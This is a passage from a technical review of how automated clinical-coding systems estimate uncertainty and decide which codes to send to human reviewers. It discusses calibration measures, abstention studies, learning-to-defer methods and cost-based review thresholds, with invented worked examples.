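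The result for top probability falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when the measure covers the whole curve, probably because, as in the ten-code example, some of the errors are among the model's most confident answers. The hybrid's result falls much less, which suggests that its extra information helps with these confident errors.

The dropout methods did worse than chance. A hospital that used one of them would have run its model many times over and ended up with more errors among the automated codes than if it had chosen cases for human review at random. Dropout did better on outpatient records that needed a single code each, where Vazhentsev and colleagues found normalised areas of 0.28 to 0.44.

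The difference may be because repeated runs disagree least about the codes the model has missed. If a code belongs in the record but the model gives it a probability of about 0.02, that probability has little room to vary between runs, so the omission looks safe. The probability of a correctly assigned code, at between 0.6 and 0.9, can vary more, so that code looks much more doubtful. This problem should be smaller when each record needs exactly one code, because the model can't leave a code out without putting another in its place.

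The contrast between the two datasets is a good reason to test an uncertainty score on the kind of coding it will be used for. It also makes ALIGN's result, which came from drug names that each needed one code, less likely to hold for hospital records. Even the MIMIC-IV test used only 50 codes, all common. The full list includes many rare codes, for which the model's uncertainty should be higher.

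### Deferring a whole record or a single code

When a record needs several codes, developers can send the whole record to a reviewer if the model's uncertainty score for it is high, or send only the uncertain codes and accept the others.

Sending single codes may be more efficient, but how well it works depends on the measure. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they deferred more of the single decisions, while F1 began to fall after about 10% had been deferred.

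The two measures part ways because most codes don't apply to most patients. Take 20 records and a list of 50 codes, which makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that 100 of the codes really apply. These numbers are invented, but they follow the same pattern:

| Decisions deferred | Codes rightly assigned | Codes missed | Codes wrongly assigned | Codes rightly left out | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
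| None | 65 | 35 | 30 | 870 | 93.5% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 55 | 20 | 15 | 810 | 96.1% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 15 | 13 | 7 | 665 | 97.1% | 0.60 |

The first 100 deferred decisions include many errors, so accuracy and F1 both improve. After that, most of the errors the system was unsure about have been deferred, and it starts to defer codes that it assigned correctly but with low confidence. Most of the remaining decisions are easy, such as leaving a pregnancy code off an elderly man's record. These count as correct answers in accuracy but don't affect F1, which is calculated only from codes that apply or that the model assigned. At 30% deferral, the system has kept only 15 of the 65 codes it got right, along with 13 errors in which it confidently left out a code that applied.

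A vendor could therefore quote 97% accuracy for the automated decisions even though the system missed nearly half of the codes that should have been assigned in them. Accuracy over yes-or-no decisions is close to useless to a hospital as a measure of safety. The hospital needs to know how many codes the system wrongly assigned and how many it missed.

Deferring whole records avoids part of this problem, because a reviewer who reads the entire note can also find missing codes. But it takes more of reviewers' time, since one doubtful code sends nine sound ones back for review. It also requires a single score for the record. If the software averages over all 50 decisions, one very doubtful code barely changes the score when the other 49 are nearly certain. If it uses the most doubtful decision instead, it may defer almost every long record.

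### Two old thresholds for accepting codes unchecked

Researchers proposed accepting codes without review when the coding system was confident in them long before language models existed. Two studies of Chinese diagnoses, a year apart, used nearly the same method and made the same recommendation, even though their results were very different.

In *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation*, Ning, Yu and Zhang (2016) matched each diagnosis to a national library of about 22,000 standard diagnoses. Their confidence score was the similarity between the doctor's words and the library entries for the chosen code. Like the distance scores above, this simple score is low when a diagnosis is unlike anything in the library. They tested the system on 16,330 diagnoses from a Beijing hospital.

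Chen, Lu and Li (2017), in *Automatic ICD-10 coding algorithm using an improved longest common subsequence*, used the same library but based their measure of similarity on the longest sequence of words two diagnoses share.

| | Ning and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.875 | 0.803 |
| Diagnoses accepted unchecked | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| F-score of the accepted codes | 97.4% | 80.0% |
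| F-score of the method overall | 91.1% | 81.1% |
| Recommendation for the accepted codes | No manual check | No manual coding |

Each diagnosis needs one code, so the F-score is close to the share of codes that are right. By that measure, about 2.6% of the codes that Ning and colleagues would accept are wrong, or roughly 330 out of 13,000. Their uncertainty score picks out errors well. The fifth of diagnoses deferred to human coders had an F-score of only 69%, so it contained about three quarters of all the errors. Random deferral would have caught about a fifth. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same diagnoses.

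In the study by Chen and colleagues, about one accepted code in five is wrong. The accepted codes also have a slightly lower F-score than the method as a whole. If both F-scores come from the same diagnoses, the threshold did not select more reliable codes. Chen and colleagues suggest lowering it to 0.5 so that the system could code about 95% of diagnoses automatically. In their test on 1,000 hepatitis diagnoses, the F-score at that threshold was 66%.

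Chen and colleagues had good evidence that their method was better than the alternatives they tried, the weakest of which had an F-score of 76%, but this doesn't show that the method is safe to use. An error rate of 20% might be acceptable for a rough search through old records but would be alarming in national disease statistics. Neither study set a maximum error rate before choosing its threshold, so both 97% and 80% could be treated as good enough.

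### Letting the model abstain

Developers could let a language model answer "don't know", which is more direct than computing an uncertainty score from outside the model. ALIGN's "None" option is a little similar, but it means that no listed code fits.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested the idea on about 2,000 medical exam questions. The model picks from a short list, as in ALIGN's task, though the questions don't involve coding. The researchers added an "abstain" option to each question. They also made a second version of every question, in which GPT-4.1-mini removed the fact most needed to answer it.

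The table gives some of the results for one of the two question banks, AMBOSS, with no examples and no step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Right, full question | Right, key fact removed | Right, key fact removed, abstaining allowed | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 52% | 49% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 45% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 36% | 25% | 45% |

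GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o never abstained in any version of the test, even though GPT-4.1 got 40% of its answers wrong when the key fact was missing. If a hospital relied on such a model to defer its own doubtful cases, reviewers would not receive any cases.

The zeros may partly reflect the instructions. The prompt said that one of the options was correct and asked the model to try its best to select it, which gave the model little reason to abstain. A prompt that explained when to abstain, or that penalized wrong answers, might have produced a different result. Still, Anjos de Almeida and colleagues found a similar reluctance with their "no code" option.

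Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem. It abstained on 37% of full questions and got 54% of the rest right, compared with 45% when it had to answer every question. If all of its abstentions had been on questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy would have risen to 72%. By this rough calculation, its abstentions achieved about a third of the possible improvement, similar to the better uncertainty scores on MIMIC-IV.

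The researchers also had people judge 49 of the altered questions, using answers from Qwen models. The reviewers thought abstaining was right for 38 of the questions. The models abstained on seven, and the reviewers agreed with five of those. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to abstain when they should but rarely abstain without need. The first claim is clearly right, since the models missed 33 of the 38. The second is doubtful. Abstaining was right for 78% of the questions, so a model that picked seven at random would have been right about five or six times, and seven cases are too few to show that the models chose better than chance.

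Token probabilities might show uncertainty even when a model never abstains. The researchers used them to build prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the average list grew from 2.4 options to 3.3 when the key fact was missing. This is only weak evidence that the probabilities pick out individual errors, because the lists have to get longer as accuracy falls to keep containing the right answer 90% of the time.

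These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may abstain more readily. But switching on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain, and *OmniMed-Jev* cites research in which a model's tendency to abstain was almost unrelated to its accuracy. Machcha and colleagues couldn't include OpenAI's reasoning models in their comparison because OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for them.

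### Training a separate model to choose the cases

An alternative is to let a second, smaller model choose which cases to pass on. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that does this for short Russian diagnoses. The system passes hard cases to a language model instead of a person, but choosing them is a similar problem.

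A conventional classifier first lists ten candidate codes for each diagnosis. A trained "gate" then determines whether to send the list to a large language model, Qwen3.5-122B, to select a code. A third component can reorder the candidates without using the language model, and a final step combines the results. The researchers tested the system on 1,511 diagnoses and counted a code as right if its first three characters were right.

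| System | Diagnoses sent to a large language model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0% | 74.3% |
| Classifier, with Qwen3.5 choosing from every list | 100% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol alone, with no list | 100% | 81.0% |
| Full system with the gate | 32% | 83.2% |

If the gate had sent a random 32% of diagnoses to Qwen, accuracy would have risen by about 2 points. The full system raised it by 9, though some of that gain comes from the component that reorders candidates. The full system also did better than sending every diagnosis to Qwen, which suggests that Qwen sometimes replaced a right code with a wrong one and that the system avoided some of these mistakes.

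The gate is trained to predict whether the language model's help will improve the answer, whereas an uncertainty score should show whether the first answer is wrong. These differ when the language model can't correct a wrong answer. In 7% of the test cases, the right code wasn't among the ten candidates, so Qwen couldn't have fixed the error. A human coder could have fixed it by searching the whole code list. A gate for human review would therefore need its own training data, taken from cases that people had reviewed.

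## Whether stated confidence matches how often codes are right

Error ranking doesn't give a hospital the error rate among its automated codes, but the hospital could estimate that rate if the confidence scores were calibrated. Scores are calibrated if codes with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, codes with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, and so on. The estimate is then simple:

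expected residual error = 1 − average confidence of the automated codes

If 800 automated codes have an average confidence of 0.95, the hospital can estimate without reference codes that about 40 are wrong. If the scores are too high, this estimate will be too low. In the ten-code example from the previous section, the seven most confident codes have an average confidence of 0.92, which implies a residual error of 8%. The actual error was 14%, though seven codes are far too few to judge calibration.

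### Expected calibration error

No test has enough codes with a confidence of exactly 0.83 to check whether 83% of them are right. Researchers therefore sort the codes into bands of similar confidence, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of codes that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of codes in each bin:

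ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of codes in bin b and n is the total. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 codes.

| Confidence | Codes | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 6%. Even with an ECE this low, a hospital that accepted only the top band would expect 4% of its automated codes to be wrong, when 10% actually would be.

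In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) aim for calibration among the accepted cases, which they call selective calibration. They train a second network to reject cases whose confidence scores are unreliable, rather than cases whose scores are low. Their system could accept a case with a confidence of 0.6, as long as the codes for similar cases are right 60% of the time. A hospital that used this method alone would know its error rate, but that rate might be far too high.

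The ECE also depends on how wide the bins are. In a wide bin, overconfidence in one part can cancel underconfidence in another. A narrow bin contains few codes, so chance alone produces a gap between confidence and accuracy. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, 2026) calculated one medical model's ECE from the same predictions with different numbers of bins, and got 1.9% with 5 bins and 3.3% with 50. They also used adaptive ECE, in which every bin holds about the same number of cases.

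### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right code and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A code with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the score a lot. The score depends on both calibration and ranking, and a change in it doesn't show which of them changed.

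The difference matters for deferral. Suppose two models each get 80% of codes right. Model A gives every code a confidence of 0.80, while Model B gives 0.99 to its right codes and 0.98 to its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, with all codes in one bin | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Normalised area (0 is random deferral, 1 is perfect) | 0 | 1 |
| Residual error after deferring 20% of codes | 20% | 0% |

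Both calibration measures favour Model A, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral because its scores give no reason to review one code before another. Model B's average confidence is almost 99%, which is far too high, but a reviewer who checks the fifth of its codes with the lowest confidence will find every error.

Model B is also much easier to fix. Developers who tested it on coded records would soon see that the codes it gives 0.98 are wrong, and they could replace that number. They can't do anything similar for Model A, because it gives the same number to right and wrong codes.

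### Temperature scaling

A common repair for overconfident models is temperature scaling. A model first computes a raw score z for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, T, before that step:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

If two options have raw scores of 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.95 when T is 1 and 0.82 when T is 2. Developers choose the T whose probabilities best fit a set of records with known correct codes.

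Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's first choice, whatever the value of T. For yes-or-no decisions, it also keeps the cases in the same order from least to most doubtful, so it can correct a hospital's estimate of its error rate but can't improve the selection of cases for review. When each case has several options, the order can shift slightly.

*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* also lists Platt scaling among the popular methods. For a yes-or-no decision, Platt scaling multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another. The added number can raise a probability from 0.4 to 0.6, so it can change both the answer and the order of review.

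### Three ways to get confidence from a language model

ALIGN takes its confidence from the token probabilities of a one-letter answer. *OmniMed-Jev* explains that when a model answers in words, these probabilities describe the next piece of text rather than the decision. A model that is certain of the diagnosis may still split its probability between "COPD" and "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", although both lead to the same code.

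Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any model. However, the model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, and the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale, as GPT-5-mini's did in the cancer study by Oni and colleagues.

The last method is to ask the model the same question several times. If seven runs out of ten give the same code, that code gets a confidence of 0.7. This number measures consistency, so developers still have to test whether codes with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. A model that has learned a wrong code for a drug may well repeat it in all ten runs.

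In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that large language models' confidence mostly matched how often they were right. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, partly because developers have since changed how they train models. *OmniMed-Jev* reviews research that found that training models to follow instructions and write answers people prefer makes them more accurate but also inflates their confidence.

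### Tests on medical text and images

There is little direct evidence on calibration in clinical coding, so the results in this part come from other tasks. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) had language models decide which research abstracts belonged in two reviews of the psychiatric literature. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash and Grok 4 Fast, and each gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with its decision.

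Models working alone were consistently poorly calibrated, even though their overall accuracy was high. High accuracy was easy to achieve in the larger review because only 71 of its 7,741 abstracts were ultimately included. A model that rejected everything would have been right 99% of the time. Most models were good at rejecting irrelevant abstracts but missed many relevant ones. Coding a hospital record has the same imbalance, since most codes don't apply to any given record.

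Godhwani and Benrimoh then had a second model check the first one's decisions, using the abstract, the criteria, and the first model's answer and confidence. This markedly reduced calibration error and improved the Brier score, but only modestly increased the number of relevant abstracts found. Checking by a second model may therefore make confidence scores more useful without solving the problem of missed abstracts.

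*OmniMed-Jev* tests a different remedy on medical images. The researchers trained two versions of the same model, which had about 2.5 billion parameters. One wrote its answer as text, and the researchers calculated each candidate answer's probability from the token probabilities. The other learned to directly assign a probability to every candidate on a list. The second version's calibration error was lower by up to a factor of ten, and its accuracy was similar on most tasks. It also received more detailed training signals, so the form of the answer may not explain the whole improvement.

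A coding system could use the same design, with candidate codes as the list. But the probabilities would add up to 1 even when the right code was missing from the list. ALIGN's lists lacked the right code for about a fifth of drugs, so its average confidence in its chosen codes could be no higher than about 0.79 if that confidence were calibrated.

*OmniMed-Jev* concludes from the medical research that a model's confidence carries little information about whether the model is right, however researchers obtain it. Most of the evidence on stated confidence supports this, but the conclusion is too broad for token probabilities, since ALIGN's entropy picked out errors much better than chance.

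### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López and colleagues give the most detailed account of calibration and deferral together. They tested models that predict which of 25 conditions a patient in intensive care has, using measurements from the electronic record and a chest X-ray. The data come from MIMIC-IV and a matching collection of X-rays. The models don't read clinical notes, so this isn't clinical coding, but they make a separate yes-or-no decision for each item on a list, as in coding a hospital record.

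*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Deterioration Risk Prediction with Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) uses AUROC as its main measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, and chance is 0.5. For the "selective" version, researchers defer the patients whose predictions have the highest entropy and calculate AUROC for the rest. They repeat this at every coverage (the share of patients not deferred) from 0 to 100% and average the results.

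| Model | AUROC, all patients | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record measurements only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4% |
| MedFuse, which combines both | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0% |
| MedFuse with rare conditions reweighted | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9% |

MedFuse's selective score is lower than its ordinary score despite a small ECE, although it should be higher if deferral removed the hardest cases. The drop was much larger for some conditions, such as strokes and similar events, where AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560, which is close to chance.

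Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that deferral fails because the models are overconfident about rare conditions, a problem that can't be seen in the average calibration error. When they split MedFuse's ECE by condition status, it was 49% for patients who had the condition and 9% for those who didn't. Conditions with a large error among patients who had them also tended to have low selective scores, and the same was true of two other models that combine records with X-rays.

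### How a calibrated model can appear miscalibrated

Splitting patients by condition status is seriously flawed because it can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 0.1 and 100 of them turn out to be ill, so its predictions are perfectly calibrated. Among the 100 ill patients, the share who are ill is 1, so the gap from the predicted risk is 0.9. Among the other 900, the share is 0, so the gap is 0.1. A model could avoid these gaps only by giving every ill patient a risk of 1 and every other patient a risk of 0, which requires perfect prediction rather than just calibration.

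The paper's definitions are inconsistent on this point. One formula groups patients by the model's prediction, which would be a fair test, but the text explaining how the researchers calculated the error groups them by their true condition. The published figures fit the second reading. The table compares results for four of the rarer conditions with those of a hypothetical model that gives every patient the same risk, equal to the share of patients with the condition. Such a model is calibrated even though it uses no information about individual patients.

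| Condition | Share of patients | MedFuse's error, patients with / without it | Imaginary model's error, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory disease | 6.3% | 92.1% / 5.5% | 93.7% / 6.3% |
| Gastrointestinal haemorrhage | 7.1% | 89.6% / 7.2% | 92.9% / 7.1% |
| Heart attack | 8.6% | 86.9% / 8.1% | 91.4% / 8.6% |
| Lower respiratory disease | 12.9% | 86.7% / 11.2% | 87.1% / 12.9% |

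An error of 92% looks disastrous, but a calibrated model that couldn't tell these patients apart would score about the same.

The figures for all 25 conditions allow a further check. If the errors come from grouping patients by their true condition, they reveal the average risk that MedFuse gave to each group. For acute kidney failure, the adaptive errors are 54.1% and 25.8%, which means an average risk of 45.9% for patients with the condition and 25.8% for those without. Since 32.3% of patients had kidney failure, the average over all patients is:

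0.323 × 0.459 + 0.677 × 0.258 = 0.323

The average predicted risk therefore equals the share of patients with the condition, as it should in a calibrated model. For the other 24 conditions, the two numbers are also within about two percentage points of each other. Risks that are too high for some patients and too low for others could cancel out in these averages, but MedFuse's overall ECE of about 2% makes large errors of that kind unlikely, so the evidence for severe miscalibration is weak.

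### How AUROC can fall when deferral works

The drop in selective AUROC has a separate, simple explanation for rare conditions. Entropy is highest when the risk is 0.5, so if nearly all risks are below 0.5, the patients with the highest entropy are also the most likely to have the condition. Deferral removes them first, and the remaining patients all have low risks that are hard to tell apart.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 0.4, 300 a risk of 0.1, and 600 a risk of 0.02. Of these 1,000 patients, 82 have the condition. If the model answers "yes" only when the risk is at least 0.5, it answers "no" every time and misses all 82.

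| Patients deferred | AUROC of the rest | Cases missed among the rest | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 82 | 8.2% |
| The 100 with a risk of 0.4 | 0.70 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Also the 300 with a risk of 0.1 | 0.50 | 12 | 2.0% |

Deferral works well here, even though AUROC falls. When reviewers check a tenth of the patients, they find almost half of the missed cases, and AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.70. With 40% deferred, residual error is down by three quarters, and AUROC is no better than chance. AUROC measures how well the model separates ill patients from well ones, but a hospital that defers cases wants to know how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

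For common conditions, the effect should go the other way. If the predicted risks lie on both sides of 0.5, deferral removes the patients near 0.5 and leaves those with very high or very low risks, who are easy to separate. MedFuse's results fit this pattern, with selective AUROC higher than ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients and lower for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The exception was conduction disorders, which affect the heart's electrical signals. The X-ray model was unusually good at detecting these, perhaps because pacemakers show up on X-rays, so MedFuse could probably give many of these patients a risk well above 0.5.

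How common a condition is could also explain much of the link between the two measures. Even a calibrated model has a large error among patients who have a rare condition, and a low selective AUROC for that condition. Lechuga López and colleagues acknowledge that rarity is probably a major cause of the pattern and that their experiments don't establish why the pattern occurs.

### What reweighting changed

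Reweighting MedFuse's training to penalise errors more heavily for patients with a rare condition raised selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764. But ordinary AUROC barely changed, so the model was hardly any better at identifying who was ill.

Reweighting mainly raised the predicted risks. Judging from the published errors, patients without upper respiratory disease received an average predicted risk of about 36% for it, although only 6% of all patients had it. Patients with predicted risks near 50% therefore rank in the middle instead of at the top. Deferring them leaves patients at both ends of the ranking, so selective AUROC rises, as it does for common conditions.

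But reweighting made calibration much worse. Adaptive ECE rose from 2.9% to 20.3%, and the Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.197. Based on the rates in the training data, a model that gave every patient the overall rate of each condition would score about 0.157, so by this measure the reweighted risks were worse than having no information about individual patients.

The ordinary ECE rose only to 4.9%, which greatly understates the damage. This is probably because it compares confidence in the model's answer with how often the answer is right, while the adaptive version compares the predicted risk with how many patients are ill. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a risk of 0.6 and another 100 a risk of 0.4, but only 10 in each group are ill. The average predicted risk is 50% and only 10% are ill, so the risks are too high by 40 points on average. The model answers "yes" for the first group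 and "no" for the second, both with a confidence of 0.6. It is right for 10 patients in the first group and 90 in the second, or 50% overall, so its confidence is only 10 points too high. A vendor that reports an ECE for yes-or-no codes should state which comparison it used.

Reweighting also changes which cases reviewers see. Without it, deferral would send them the patients most likely to have a rare condition. After reweighting, many of those patients would automatically get a "yes" instead, including many who don't have the condition. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

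The study shows that an average over many conditions can be misleading. Patients who had upper respiratory disease received an average risk of only about 8%, so MedFuse would have confidently and wrongly answered "no" for most of them, and many of those answers would have gone unchecked. The main cause is that MedFuse can hardly distinguish these patients from others (AUROC 0.65), which better calibration wouldn't fix. Researchers would need a risk-coverage curve for each condition, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately, to find out how many such errors deferral would catch.

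### Calibration for rare codes

An overall calibration error is almost meaningless on a full code list. Suppose a patient's record needs ten codes from a list of 70,000, and a model gives every code a probability of zero. The model misses all ten codes, but its ECE and Brier score are both only 10 ÷ 70,000, or about 0.01%, because it is right about the other 69,990.

Restricting the test to the codes that the model proposes removes this problem, but rare codes can still disappear into the average. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 codes, each with a confidence of 0.9:

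| Codes proposed | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common codes | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Rare codes | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but nearly half of its rare codes are wrong. A hospital that accepted codes at 0.9 confidence would correctly predict the total number of errors but would not know that almost half of them were in rare diagnoses. Temperature scaling with a single T couldn't fix this, because it would raise or lower confidence in common and rare codes together.

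Developers should check calibration separately for common and rare codes, grouping cases by the code the model proposed. This code is known before anyone checks the answer, so grouping by it won't make a calibrated model look poorly calibrated just because a condition is rare. Most rare codes appear too seldom to check individually. If a calibrated model proposes a code 20 times with a confidence of 0.95, we would expect one error, but zero or three would not be surprising. Developers would have to pool many rare codes, which could hide poor calibration on any one of them.

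Missing codes need a separate check because the model doesn't propose them. If the model gives a calibrated probability to every code on the list, the probabilities of the codes it left out add up to the expected number of missing codes. For example, if it leaves out 200 codes with a probability of 0.01 each, we should expect about two to be missing. None of these codes would look doubtful enough to defer on its own, but the total could justify sending the whole record to a reviewer.

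Developers can use a model's probabilities to estimate how many codes a record is missing only if codes given a probability of 0.01 apply about 1% of the time. If the model leaves out 200 such codes, the record should be missing about two, but at a true rate of 3% it would be missing about six. Developers could test this with fairly few records, since 1,000 records with 200 such codes each would provide 200,000 decisions, and the codes should apply in about 2,000 of them.

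## Which codes are worth a reviewer's time

The measures in the last two sections count all errors as equally bad and all reviews as equally useful, even though a wrong code can cost a few dollars or thousands and a reviewer can't always correct it. To decide which codes to defer, a hospital has to compare the expected cost of accepting each code with the expected cost of sending it to a person.

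### A threshold based on costs

Researchers trace this comparison to Chow (1970), who studied the trade-off between a system's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a version in which every rejection has the same cost, c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If a review costs $5 and a wrong code costs $200, c is 0.025, so the software should accept only codes with at least 97.5% confidence.

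This threshold assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers sometimes choose the wrong code, the hospital has to count their errors too:

cost of accepting = model's chance of error × cost of a wrong code

cost of deferring = cost of review + reviewer's chance of error × cost of a wrong code

Deferring is cheaper when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing both by the cost of a wrong code gives the rule:

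defer if model's chance of error > reviewer's chance of error + (cost of review ÷ cost of a wrong code)

Suppose reviewers get 10% of codes wrong. For a $200 error, the threshold is 10% + 2.5%, or 12.5%. For a $50 error, it is 10% + 10%, or 20%. The last two columns of the table show the rule applied to a code with a 15% chance of being wrong.

| Cost of a wrong code | Defer if the chance of error exceeds | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of deferring |
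|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60% | $1.50 | $6 |
| $50 | 20% | $7.50 | $10 |
| $200 | 12.5% | $30 | $25 |
| $1,000 | 10.5% | $150 | $105 |

The same code, with the same uncertainty, should go to a reviewer in the last two rows but not in the first two. The threshold never falls below 10%, however expensive the error, because a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time can't improve on a model that is wrong less often. A hospital that assumed its reviewers were perfect would send them a code with a 5% chance of a $200 error, paying an expected $25 to avoid an expected loss of $10.

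These calculations treat each code as a separate review, but a coder who has read the note in a hospital record to check one code can check the others quickly. Suppose a record has three codes, each with a 12% chance of being wrong and a cost of $200 if it is. Reviewing one code lowers its chance of being wrong by 2 percentage points, which reduces the expected cost of errors by $4. That doesn't justify a $5 review. If the same $5 covers all three codes, the expected cost falls by $12, so the review is worthwhile.

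### When good ranking is enough

Suppose reviewers can check exactly 200 of every 1,000 codes, all errors are equally serious, and reviewers are equally accurate on every code. The hospital should send them the 200 codes most likely to be wrong, so it only needs a score that ranks codes well by how likely they are to be wrong. ALIGN's entropy would work, even though it is measured in bits and isn't a probability.

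A cost threshold needs calibrated probabilities because the software compares each code's stated chance of error with the threshold. If a wrong code costs $50 and a deferred one costs $10, the threshold is 20%. In the previous section's invented table of 1,000 codes, 300 had an average confidence of 0.80, but only 74% of them were right. Their stated 20% chance of error doesn't exceed the threshold, so software that treated them as one group would accept them all. At their true error rate of 26%, each accepted code costs $13 on average. Accepting all 300 therefore costs the hospital $900 more than deferring them, although the calibration error for the whole test was only about 6%.

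Poor calibration does no harm if it leaves a code on the same side of the review threshold. If the threshold is below 40%, a model that estimates a 40% chance of error when the true figure is 60% still sends the code to a reviewer. Developers with a threshold in mind should therefore test calibration most carefully around it.

A fixed quota needs calibration too if some errors cost more than others. In this example, the model halves every chance of error, which leaves the ranking unchanged:

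| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if wrong | $200 | $50 |
| True chance of error | 20% | 40% |
| Net saving from a review | $15 | $10 |
| Chance of error according to the model | 10% | 20% |
| Net saving, calculated from the model's figure | −$5 | $0 |

A reviewer with time for one code should check A, given the true chances, but a hospital using the model's figures would choose B and might conclude that neither was worth checking.

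Quotas keep the workload steady, whereas a cost threshold might defer 100 codes one day and 400 the next. But a quota can make reviewers check codes that aren't worth the $5, or skip many that are.

### Learning to defer

The rule above uses the same reviewer error rate for every code, but people find some codes much harder than others. Learning-to-defer methods compare the model's likely error with the human's on the same case. The gate in Kopanichuk and colleagues' system similarly estimated whether a second model's help would improve an answer.

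The invented figures below are for two kinds of drug entry in an old trial:

| Drug entry | Model is right | Reviewer is right | Errors avoided per 100 entries deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, with no reason for use in the file | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| A misspelt brand name | 75% | 97% | 22 |

An uncertainty score would send aspirin to the reviewer first, even though the reviewer can only guess too. Learning to defer would send the misspelt names instead. Aspirin becomes worth sending if the reviewer can open the patient's full record and find out why the patient took it. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this, since their expert may have information that the model lacks.

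They prove that, if all errors cost the same and review is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the human's chance of being right on a case is at least as high as the model's. To learn this rule, they add one more possible output, "defer", to the model's ordinary answers. The model then learns by minimising this quantity over the training cases:

loss = −log P(right answer) − m × log P(defer)

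Here m is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. The model can lower its loss by giving more probability to the right answer or, only when the expert was right, to "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would learn the best rule.

A simpler method is to train the model as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. In theory this also leads to the best rule, but Mozannar and Sontag show that it can fail when the model is too simple for the whole task. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained on both groups does badly on each, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller group.

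This solution minimises errors but sends most cases to the expert, which would defeat the purpose of automated coding. A coding system would have to include the cost of each review, which the method allows.

The training data is harder to get, because each case needs the record, the right answer and the human's own answer. Sets of coded records usually have only one human answer, which researchers use as the reference code. If they also used it as the expert's answer, the expert would appear to be right every time. Unless training penalized deferral, the system would learn to defer every case. ALIGN's simulation also treated reviewers as always right, because it used the reference codes as their answers.

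A hospital would therefore need a second coder to code a sample of records independently, and a more reliable way to decide which codes were right. The sample would have to be large enough to estimate how often coders make mistakes on different kinds of cases, including rare ones. Those estimates might not hold in practice, because a coder who sees the model's suggestion may choose a different code from one who doesn't. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on everyday images, offensive language and chest X-rays, with simulated experts for the X-rays, but not on clinical coding.

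### Errors that a reviewer can fix

The most doubtful answer is not always the one most worth checking. In September 2026, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, proposed ranking answers by what a review is likely to achieve:

review value = chance of error × ease of correction × harm ÷ cost of review

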